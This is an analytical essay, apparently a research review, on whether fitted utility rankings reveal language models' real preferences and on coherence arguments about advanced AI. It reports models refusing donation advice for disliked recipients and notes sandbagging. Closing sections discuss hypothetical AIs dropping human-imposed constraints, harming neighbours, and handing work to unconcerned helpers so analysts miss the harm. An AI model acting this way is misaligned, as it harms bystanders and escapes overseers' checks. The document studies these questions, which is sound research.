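This is strong evidence that these rankings did not act as incentives in these tasks. The evidence is weaker for outcomes that a model strongly dislikes. In three of the four domains, even the low-ranked outcomes were lives saved, so both prompts usually offered something good. When the researchers tied success to a harmful cause, the work got worse. They had chosen those causes independently of the fitted rankings, but models would presumably have ranked them near the bottom. If the ranked outcomes had included these causes, the fitted utilities might have predicted the decline.

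Equal effort doesn't prove that a model has no preferences. A conscientious translator may care more about pandas than eels and still translate equally well for clients who support either. Developers likewise train models to be helpful whatever the user supports. Still, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that utility maximisation shapes what models produce, whereas in this experiment a model's ranking had no detectable influence on how well it wrote.

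### Donation advice and persistence

Preferences do predict some other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of recipients from a list of 72 possible donation recipients and asked which they preferred. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess that works much like the Bradley–Terry model. In separate conversations, they asked which recipient a user should donate to. The ratings from the two sets of answers had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the models' allocations had correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 with their preferences.

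However, the two questions are very similar. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" both call for a judgement between the same two names, and the second prompt described the decision as subjective. The refusals are more surprising, because nobody had asked the models to act on their preferences. All five models refused more often to give donation advice when it concerned recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

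The link weakened when the models had to perform a task. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading questions would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. For one of the first two, accuracy ranged from 88.9 to 89.5 percent. On longer tasks involving web searches and computer security, they found no effect, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. They add that they did not directly measure sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

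Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a larger influence on a simpler task. They asked models to rate leisure activities and then, in a separate conversation, to choose between two activities at random for a group of friends. Several models picked their highly rated activities more often than expected by chance. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the correlation between ratings and picks was 0.82. It fell to nearly zero when the model could use a tool that tossed a coin. Claude Opus 4.8's picks followed its view of what would be good for the friends more closely than its own ratings.

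In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also told models to send money with a tool that always failed and counted how many times each model tried. Every model tried more times for some recipients than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most attempts when they could choose the recipient.

This result need not contradict Zhou and Ackerman's. Betley and colleagues measured persistence with a broken tool, not the quality of an essay, and they did not test whether a utility fitted to each recipient predicts the number of attempts. But their result does show that the null result for writing should not be extended to every kind of effort.

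### Separating preferences from mistakes

When a fitted ranking fails to predict behaviour, the agent may have different preferences in the new setting, or it may be pursuing the same preferences badly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to estimate an agent's preferences and the flaws in its decision-making together. Its utility function weights the agent's own earnings, a partner's earnings, the gap between them and the effect on the environment. Other parameters account for an agent that discounts the future, plans only one round ahead, repeats its last action, chooses imprecisely or sometimes picks at random.

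They fitted this model to the choices of three language models in three games in which each player's choices affect the other's earnings. They also fitted a simpler version to 15 tests of preferences, ten of them established and five designed for the study. Most of the tests ask how to divide money or how much to give up for the environment. The language models valued a partner's earnings about as much as their own on the tests, but gave a partner's earnings almost no weight in the games. Estimates from the tests underestimated how much the language models earned for themselves in the games, even in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for.

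Utilities fitted to choices in one game helped predict choices in another. The researchers gave the language models characters to play, such as someone who cares only about the environment. Utilities fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model would pursue its assigned priorities perfectly. As in the donation experiments, the fitted utilities were most useful in settings like the one they came from.

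Fitting a joint model does not always show whether a choice reflects a preference or a mistake. Suppose an agent takes the more generous of two options 80 percent of the time. It may always prefer generosity but toss a coin in 40 percent of its decisions. Or it may follow a Bradley–Terry model in which the generous option is worth 1.39 units more. Doubling the stakes could separate these explanations, because the agent that tosses coins would still be generous 80 percent of the time, while the other would be generous 94 percent of the time. Other pairs of explanations are harder to separate, such as indifference to a partner and failure to foresee that the partner will retaliate. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision errors.

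An agent's choices also depend on its beliefs, so the same choice can fit different utilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) study medical diagnoses by language models in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* If a model diagnoses a disease that it thinks is 20 percent likely, it is acting as though missing the disease were at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it thinks the disease is 60 percent likely, it could make the same diagnosis while treating the two errors as equally bad. The researchers therefore asked the models for the probability separately before estimating how much weight they gave each error. The models were poor at describing the weights that best explained their own decisions, and at adopting different weights when told to.

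Separating errors from preferences would help a study of repair distinguish a fall in the error rate from a change in preferences. But the model that Abels and colleagues use still gives the agent one consistent utility function, so it would have to treat a stable preference cycle as some kind of mistake.

### Reading utilities from internal activity

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number in one of these lists by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total predicts something they already know about the text. If the total also predicts it for new text, the internal activity contains that information in an easily readable form.

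Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the mean and spread of each outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity as it processed the outcome's description. They used these predictions to forecast the model's choices. The forecasts were hardly better than chance for a Llama model with one billion parameters, but for one with 70 billion they were nearly as accurate as forecasts from utilities fitted directly to the choices. The researchers regard this as direct evidence that the larger model represents utilities internally.

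A probe can also succeed by using information that the model does not use when it chooses. For example, activity that records only whether an outcome involves a death would help predict the outcome's utility. To find out whether the model uses this information, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the choice changes.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to two open models' choices between tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story. They then trained a probe on each model's internal activity to predict those utilities. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the fitted utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the tasks came from a topic left out of the probe's training. A probe trained on a separate model that encodes only the content of text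 did worse.

They also checked whether the probe followed a change in preferences. When Gemma acted as its usual assistant, the probe scored harmful tasks well below harmless ones. When Gemma was prompted to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks higher. The probe on the separate text encoder, given the same conversations, still scored them lower. The probe on Gemma was therefore responding to more than the text's content.

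The probe's weights define a direction in the model's internal activity. As Gemma read two tasks, the researchers added a small amount of this direction to the activity for one task and subtracted the same amount for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task was about 99 percent when they added the direction for that task and about 1 percent when they subtracted it. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

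Bianco and Shiller (2026) give a second example, from a smaller Gemma model, in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*. The model chose a number from 1 to 3 and received that many points, but some prompts said that choosing 3 would cause pain or that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The researchers took the difference between the model's average activity for pleasure prompts and for pain prompts. Adding this difference to the model's activity shifted its preference between answering "2" and "3".

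Steering is better evidence than prediction alone that an internal variable takes part in choosing. For Gemma, the steering result counts against the idea that a fitted utility is only a convenient summary of behaviour. The result may not hold for other language models, because Gilg and colleagues could not get a similar effect from Qwen-3.5-122B, the other model they tested. They also found several directions that predict preferences, and do not claim that theirs is the only one.

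Training could have produced the variable directly, so these results do not show that it arose because a model resolved conflicts among its preferences. A probe that gives each option one number will rank the options consistently whether or not the choices are consistent. For the agent with the 60, 90 and 65 percent shares, a perfect probe trained on the Bradley–Terry utilities would score A above C, even though the agent would choose C over A most of the time. The analyst removed the cycle before training the probe, so the probe could not have learned it.

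The evil character shows that a model can use such a variable and still have conflicting rankings. Its fitted utilities correlated slightly negatively with those of the usual assistant, yet the same direction could steer the choices of both. A model that acts on a mixture of rankings could therefore use one mechanism for all of them.

### A test that would observe repair

To see whether an agent resolves its own inconsistency, and whether a fitted utility foretells how, researchers would have to follow the same preferences through the whole process. An experiment could proceed as follows:

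1. Find stable cycles. Ask about every pair within small groups of options, in both orders and several wordings, and let the agent say that it has no preference. Keep only the cycles that appear again in a fresh round of questions, since some of those in the first round will be accidents.
2. Fit the rankings before the agent sees any conflict, and record which preferences each ranking expects to give way. For the agent with the 60, 90 and 65 percent shares, the Kemeny and Bradley–Terry rankings disagree about whether the preference for C over A will survive. If the agent's internal activity is accessible, take probe readings for the three options too.
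3. Show the agent its three conflicting answers with a neutral note, and let it change any of them or none. Ask identical copies of the agent the same questions again without mentioning a conflict. Show other copies three of their answers that are already consistent.
4. See which preference gives way. If agents reversed one link of each cycle at random, a ranking that predicted a single reversal would be right about a third of the time. In 100 repaired cycles, luck would rarely produce more than 43 correct predictions. Compare the result with the copies that merely answered again, because weak preferences may flip more often for no particular reason.
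5. Check whether the change lasts. Return to the three options in new conversations, with new wording, with slightly better and worse versions, and with tasks that the agent must actually carry out. Then repeat the probe readings.

The last step would help expose an agent that has only adopted a rule for answering. Under the alphabetical rule, for example, its answers would become consistent, but its advice to users and the probe readings for A and C might not change. The probe would be most informative if researchers trained it on other options beforehand and read it while the agent compared each pair. They could then see whether A's reading had moved from below C's to above it after the repair. The agent's own account of its change of mind would be weaker evidence, because the models in the medical study described the costs behind their decisions poorly.

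An ordinary language model begins each conversation with the same parameters and no record of the last one, so it cannot carry a change of mind forward. Testing whether a change of mind persists makes more sense for an agent that keeps notes or can arrange its own retraining. If the agent writes itself a note that it now prefers B to A, researchers could delete the note and ask again. If the preference cycle returned immediately, that would suggest the note had been overriding the old preference.

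Researchers have carried out many of these steps in separate experiments. Benjamin and colleagues showed students their cycles and tested some of the students again weeks later, but they had no comparison group and had not fitted a ranking to each student beforehand. Ajayi and colleagues found inconsistent choices in language models but did not show them to the models. Gilg and colleagues measured and altered a variable that affects choices, but did not follow a conflict to its resolution. They did not show a model its own cycle and record which preference it gave up, and neither did Mazeika, Slama, Abels and their colleagues, or Zhou and Ackerman.

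## What coherence arguments about advanced AI infer from consistent behaviour

Many writers on advanced AI expect its preferences to become consistent. A sceptic might say they make the same mistake as the colleague in the opening example, who inferred that an agent had settled on a ranking because the ranking fit its choices. This criticism applies most to people who infer values from fitted utilities. Some writers argue instead from what an agent loses by being inconsistent, without using a fitted utility function, and others predict only how an agent will look to us. Katja Grace also makes a claim about where an agent ends up after it reforms its preferences. If she is right, a utility function fitted to the agent's earlier choices might predict how it will resolve its inconsistencies.

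### Losses as a reason to change

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent with inconsistent preferences is liable to lose things it values.
2. A capable agent that can examine itself will notice this.
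3. It will change its preferences if the change is cheap enough.
4. So capable agents that can modify themselves will become consistent.

Omohundro thinks a self-improving AI would correct more of its weaknesses than people or animals do. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that business rivals or competing species have found. An AI inspecting its own design would look for every weakness, including those nobody had yet exploited.

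Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. An agent that pays for taxis from Berkeley to San Francisco, on to San Jose and back to Berkeley can notice that it is back where it started with $150 less, and object to that, without knowing any decision theory.

None of these premises involves a fitted utility function, so the argument does not rely on such a function to describe how an agent resolves its inconsistent preferences. Its weak point is the assumption that an agent with an incentive to change will do so, which depends on conditions like the four that Grace listed.

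*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) separates three ways in which the disadvantages of inconsistency could lead to consistent AI. An agent might reform itself, its makers or its training might make it consistent, or consistent agents might outcompete the rest. The agent repairs its own preferences only in the first case. Arbital's page describes agents that modify themselves, but it also mentions programmers who don't want their AI to spend money on circular taxi rides, and training that rewards an agent for avoiding such rides. Advanced AI could therefore turn out to be consistent, as predicted, without any AI having repaired its own preferences.

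Grace suggests that the incentive may be weak, because people still make inconsistent choices between Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She adds that this evidence may be a poor guide to AI, because computers have quickly managed things that took evolution far longer.

Language models might be unable to respond to the incentive. They choose each word according to how probable it is as a continuation of the text, and Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a model choosing this way in separate conversations is bound to produce preference cycles. His argument assumes that the model is uncertain which preference to state. A nearly certain model, which gave the answer that fits one ranking 99 percent of the time, would produce a cycle in its answers to three questions only about 1 percent of the time. Goldstein allows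 that a model might choose consistently within a single conversation, but he thinks another agent would then replace the one in that conversation, and any repair the first one made to its preferences would be lost.

### Avoiding the loss without changing a preference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent will be open to avoidable losses unless it acts as an expected utility maximiser. Writers on AI often cite theorems as if they showed this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, identifies the preferences that expected utility can represent, but it is not about losses. Money-pump arguments are about losses, but they rest on assumptions about how agents choose.

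Thornley's main example concerns gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent cannot rank a violin against a boat, and adding or subtracting $10 would not change that. It swaps the violin for the boat, then swaps the boat and $10 for the violin. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it has lost $10. Yudkowsky infers from this that agents will close such gaps, because a dealer can get an agent with a gap to trade in whichever direction benefits the dealer.

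Thornley instead proposes that the agent never take anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up the violin, it refuses to take the violin minus $10. It keeps the boat and loses nothing, but still cannot rank the boat against the violin. A ranking with the boat at the top would fit these choices perfectly, although the agent never came to prefer the boat.

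Thornley's proof that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences assumes that those preferences contain no cycle. The earlier agent that starts with B has a cycle, because it prefers B to A, A to C and C to B. It swaps B for C. The policy then forbids it to take A, because it has given up B and prefers B to A. This stops the money pump, but the agent has to keep C although it prefers A. Like the agent with the alphabetical rule, it has protected itself by no longer acting on one of its preferences, which it may still have.

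### Agents that look consistent to us

Arbital's page also contains a more cautious argument:

1. People can predict a particular inconsistency in advance only if it is simple enough for them to work out.
2. If people can work it out, a strongly optimised agent can too.
3. An inconsistency large enough for people to care about will harm the agent enough to be worth removing.
4. So people will be unable to predict any large inconsistency in a strongly optimised agent.

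This conclusion is about human observers, so it allows the agent to be inconsistent in ways that we fail to foresee. Suppose someone asks an advanced AI how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, and it says 60 percent. Asked next how likely it is that both the statement and a certain lemma are true, it says 70 percent, because the lemma helps to prove the statement and thinking about it makes the AI more confident. These answers are inconsistent, since two statements cannot be more likely to both be true than one of them is alone. Arbital accepts that even advanced agents may give answers like these, because perfect consistency takes too much computation.

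In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky says the same about cycles. If a powerful AI's choices form a cycle because avoiding it would be too hard to compute, we won't see the cycle either, so he suggests it may make sense for us to think of the AI as if it had a consistent ranking.

Other writers also limit their claims to behaviour. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, presents the argument as a prediction that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* defines "wanting" without any claim about the AI's internal states: an AI "wants" something if it keeps returning to the same target whatever obstacles it meets.

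The appearance argument is mistaken only if someone adds that an agent that looks consistent has no internal conflict. Grace illustrates why this does not follow with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect only the second couple to resolve their disagreement and drive off.

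Her other example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for roughly what $5 would have bought. If the assistant cares about the membership, the extra classes and the money, but weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a conflict to resolve. It has this conflict even though an analyst could find a utility function that fits all its choices, perhaps one on which the assistant enjoys talking to the salesperson.

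### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Grace was replying to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had argued that any behaviour fits some utility function. For example, an analyst can construct a function that a creature twitching on the floor maximises perfectly. The function assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the creature does in each exact situation, counting the whole past as part of the situation, and 0 to anything else.

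Shah argued against the idea that maximising a utility function implies pursuing goals in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as technically sound, but says it overlooks a connection between consistency and goals. His argument also applies to how an agent repairs its inconsistent preferences. If analysts may use any utility function they like, finding one that fits gives them no information about what is going on inside the agent, including whether anything there has changed.

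Grace answers that consistency depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour. If the twitching creature has conflicting preferences, notices them and can change them, it will change, and its behaviour probably will too. This answer requires a way to identify preferences inside a creature, and Grace admits that it is unclear what should count as one. Her tentative test is whether something in the creature tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in many different circumstances. This test still relies on behaviour, though on much more of it than a single record of choices. Steering experiments like the one on Gemma offer a better test.

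John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, answers Shah's objection in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) by restricting the utility function to the state of the world at some final time. Suppose an agent can reach Berkeley, San Francisco or San Jose from any of the three in one step, and cares only where it ends up. It always goes from Berkeley to San Francisco, from San Francisco to San Jose, and from San Jose to Berkeley.

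With one step left, an agent in Berkeley could finish in any of the three cities. It moves to San Francisco, so if its rule is best, San Francisco must be at least as good as the other two. By the same reasoning, its move from San Francisco to San Jose implies that San Jose is at least as good as the others, and its move from San Jose to Berkeley implies the same about Berkeley. The rule can be best only if all three cities are equally good, in which case every rule is equally good.

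If the agent could also value the journeys, Shah's construction would work again, because we could say the agent likes travelling in that direction. With the restriction, some behaviour fits no interesting utility function, so a good fit gives us information about how the agent acts.

The theorem shows whether any values over final states could make a complete rule for acting the best one. The rule stays the same throughout the proof, so no conflict is resolved and the theorem cannot be used to infer an inner change. Wentworth says that coherence is about revealed preferences, and that an agent may have other kinds of preference that differ from them. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* complains that people defend the modest claim that a utility function can represent an AI's behaviour, then go on as if they had shown that the AI is a utility maximiser internally.

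### Better fits as evidence of values

Mazeika and colleagues do start from fits. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

1. A single utility function predicts the choices of more capable language models better.
2. A good fit shows that a model's preferences are coherent and reflect an underlying order.
3. So as language models become more capable, they form coherent value systems.

Shah's objection does not defeat this argument, because the researchers could use only functions that give each outcome a fixed place on one scale, and such functions failed to predict random answers.

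Whether the fit supports the conclusion depends on what "value system" means. If it means a ranking that summarises the choices, the fit supports the conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues sometimes use the phrase this way, as in their claim that language models have meaningful values "in a decision-theoretic sense". If it means something inside the model that produces the choices, the fit is not enough. The researchers also cite their probes, and later steering experiments on other models support this reading better. If it means that the model has reconciled its conflicting preferences, neither the fit nor the probes support the conclusion.

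The paper says that as models grow in capability, "they also appear to form increasingly coherent value structures". This can be read as describing a single model that becomes more consistent, but the evidence comes from comparing separate models. The paper also says that AI systems adopt whatever values they acquire during training, which would not require a model to resolve its own inconsistent preferences. Readers who treat the rising accuracy of the fitted utility function as a record of self-correction are therefore mistaking a better fit for a model repairing its preferences. That criticism is only partly fair to the researchers, whose main overstatement is to go from summarising a model's choices to claiming that its preferences "derive from" a value system.

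A comment on *What do people mean when they say that something will become more ...* gives an example of how a fitted utility function could mislead. The commenter chooses among cherries, plums and oranges, and tends not to pick whichever they ate last. A ranking of the three fruits would predict these choices badly, but the commenter just likes variety and has no conflict to resolve. If they lost interest in variety and ate only cherries, a ranking would fit perfectly, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that they had resolved an inconsistency in their preferences.

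The post discusses what it means for an AI to become "more like" a utility maximiser, given that almost anything maximises some function. Its most promising answer is that the AI's apparent preferences stay the same over time and under small, arbitrary changes to the situation. This standard is useful and more demanding than accuracy on held-out pairs. However, it would measure only how steady the AI's choices are, and they could become steadier for any of the reasons a fit can improve.

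### Where a reformed agent ends up

Grace's claim about reformed agents would connect fits with repairs. Her reasoning is roughly this:

1. A process that reforms an inconsistent agent starts from the preferences the agent already has.
2. The process removes conflicts among those preferences, and has no reason to introduce unrelated ones.
3. So the reformed agent will usually resemble the original, with less conflict.

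She imagines an agent that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. She thinks the agent is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting red squares, a particular sequence of purchases or a ride on a dolphin.

If agents do correct their preferences this way, a price fitted to an agent's inconsistent trades is a reasonable forecast of the price it will adopt. Grace offers this as an initially plausible hypothesis about a wide range of agents, and she does not claim to have proved it. She also says that the right way for an agent to correct its preferences may not be well defined, and that what it does will depend on its design.

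Omohundro gives some support to the idea that an agent that reforms its preferences will not end up with very strange ones. An agent that judges changes to itself by its present goals will try to avoid changes that would make it act against them. A book-loving AI would guard against anyone giving it the goal of burning books. By the same reasoning, an agent that trades balls would have little reason to turn itself into one that wants to ride dolphins.

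This does not help us choose between prices of ten and fifteen, however, because the agent's present preferences are compatible with both. If other traders offer to exchange red balls for twelve blue ones each, an agent that has stayed close to its original preferences will sell its red balls if it settled on ten, but buy more if it settled on fifteen.

There is also no single midpoint for the agent to choose. If a red ball is worth between ten and fifteen blue ones, the midpoint is 12.5. But we could also say that a blue ball is worth between one-tenth and one-fifteenth of a red one. The midpoint is then one-twelfth, which makes a red ball worth twelve blue ones. An analyst has to pick one of these averages, and nothing in the description of the agent suggests that the agent would pick the same one.

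The agent might not settle on any exchange rate between red and blue balls. It may be unable to rank a red ball against twelve blue ones, and it could follow Thornley's policy and never close this gap in its preferences. Or its exchange rate may depend on something the analyst has left out. Grace notes that an agent that consistently trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days is under no obvious internal pressure to change.

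An agent with cyclic preferences does not necessarily end up at the analyst's best fit, even if it changes as few preferences as possible. The agent with the 60, 90 and 65 percent shares could not reach its Bradley–Terry ranking by reversing only one preference. The evidence from people is mixed. The Cornell students moved as a group in the direction a fitted formula implied, but people choosing between jobs changed their views in whichever direction the job's location pushed them.

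Reflection can also change an agent's views more than resolving the conflict requires. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes ethical thinking as a back-and-forth between intuitions about particular cases and general principles that explain and revise them. A principle that someone adopts to settle one pair of cases applies to many others. If it changes their views about those too, they may end up with very different views overall, which a count of their original conflicts would not have predicted.

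### An AI with a weak concern for humans

Suppose an AI manages building projects and makes 1,000 choices between a faster plan and a slower one. In 900 cases neither plan would hurt anyone, and the AI always picks the faster plan. In the other 100, only the faster plan would harm people who live nearby. The AI picks the slower plan in 30 of these cases and the faster plan in 70.

An analyst looks for the ranking that agrees with the most choices. If the faster plan always ranks higher, the ranking agrees with 970 of the 1,000 choices. If the slower plan ranks higher whenever people are at risk, it agrees with 930. The analyst therefore reports a ranking that contains no concern for people, gives its accuracy as 97 percent and puts the other 30 choices down to noise. (A model with a separate term for harm would show that the AI chooses the faster plan less often when people are at risk, but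 not why.)

Now suppose that the AI spared the neighbours in exactly those cases where a report gave their names. The AI looks back over its decisions, sees that the names made the difference and thinks about whether they should have. It could reach any of these conclusions:

| The AI's conclusion | Cases in which it spares the neighbours | Decisions it would now change |
|---|---|---|
| Names don't matter, and neither do neighbours | 0 | 30 |
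| It should protect people whose names it knows | 30 | 0 |
| Names don't matter, and every neighbour counts | 100 | 70 |

The agent could also adopt a weak concern for everyone and spare the neighbours whenever the delay would be less than a week. All these policies are consistent, but the analyst's ranking matches only the policy that drops the concern.

We cannot infer from Grace's claim which policy the AI will choose. If it decides that names are irrelevant, dropping its concern would change 30 decisions and extending it to everyone would change 70, so dropping it looks like the smaller change. But if 70 of the reports had included names, the figures and the analyst's ranking would be reversed because people had filled in the reports differently, not because the AI cared more or less about anyone.

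Writers on AI disagree about whether such a concern would survive. According to *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares worry that a self-improving AI would remove constraints that people had put on it. The AI might find the constraints incoherent, discover loopholes in them or decide that they were never part of what it really valued. The post presents this as a best understanding of their worry and does not endorse it.

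The author can imagine agents that would keep their constraints after reflecting on them. In the author's own life, having to get someone's permission feels like an obstacle, while wanting to be nice to their partner feels like part of who they are. An AI would probably drop its hesitation over named neighbours if it felt like an obstacle, but might extend it to everyone if it felt like part of itself. The 1,000 recorded choices could be the same in both cases.

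The same post attributes a more hopeful view to the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. They think advanced AI would probably not kill everyone, and one reason the post gives is that people are likely to be of some interest to agents that resemble language models. On this view, people might even be fairly well off, although they would not control the resources of the wider universe. The author does not find it obvious that people would be well off.

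The pressure to become consistent does not settle this disagreement. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In his talk, he also expects them to protect those functions. An AI that counted its concern for people among its goals would therefore defend it, while one that saw the concern as an irrational habit would have a reason to remove it. Omohundro recognises that an AI with several goals, such as a chess-playing machine that is also supposed to play checkers, has to decide how to weigh them, but his argument only gives it a reason to decide and does not determine which weights it should choose.

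The concern might also survive if sparing a few neighbours hardly slowed the AI's projects. Arbital's page makes an exception for inconsistencies that do the agent no damage, since the agent would have no reason to use even a little computing power to remove them. The AI might then go on protecting neighbours with names and harming the others indefinitely.

Even an AI that keeps its concern might not apply it to everything it causes. Omohundro suggests that an AI with a built-in revulsion to changing itself could build other agents to do what it cannot. The building manager could similarly hand its projects to helpers that had no concern for neighbours. An analyst who tested only the manager would see the same choices as before and could miss the harm done by the helpers.
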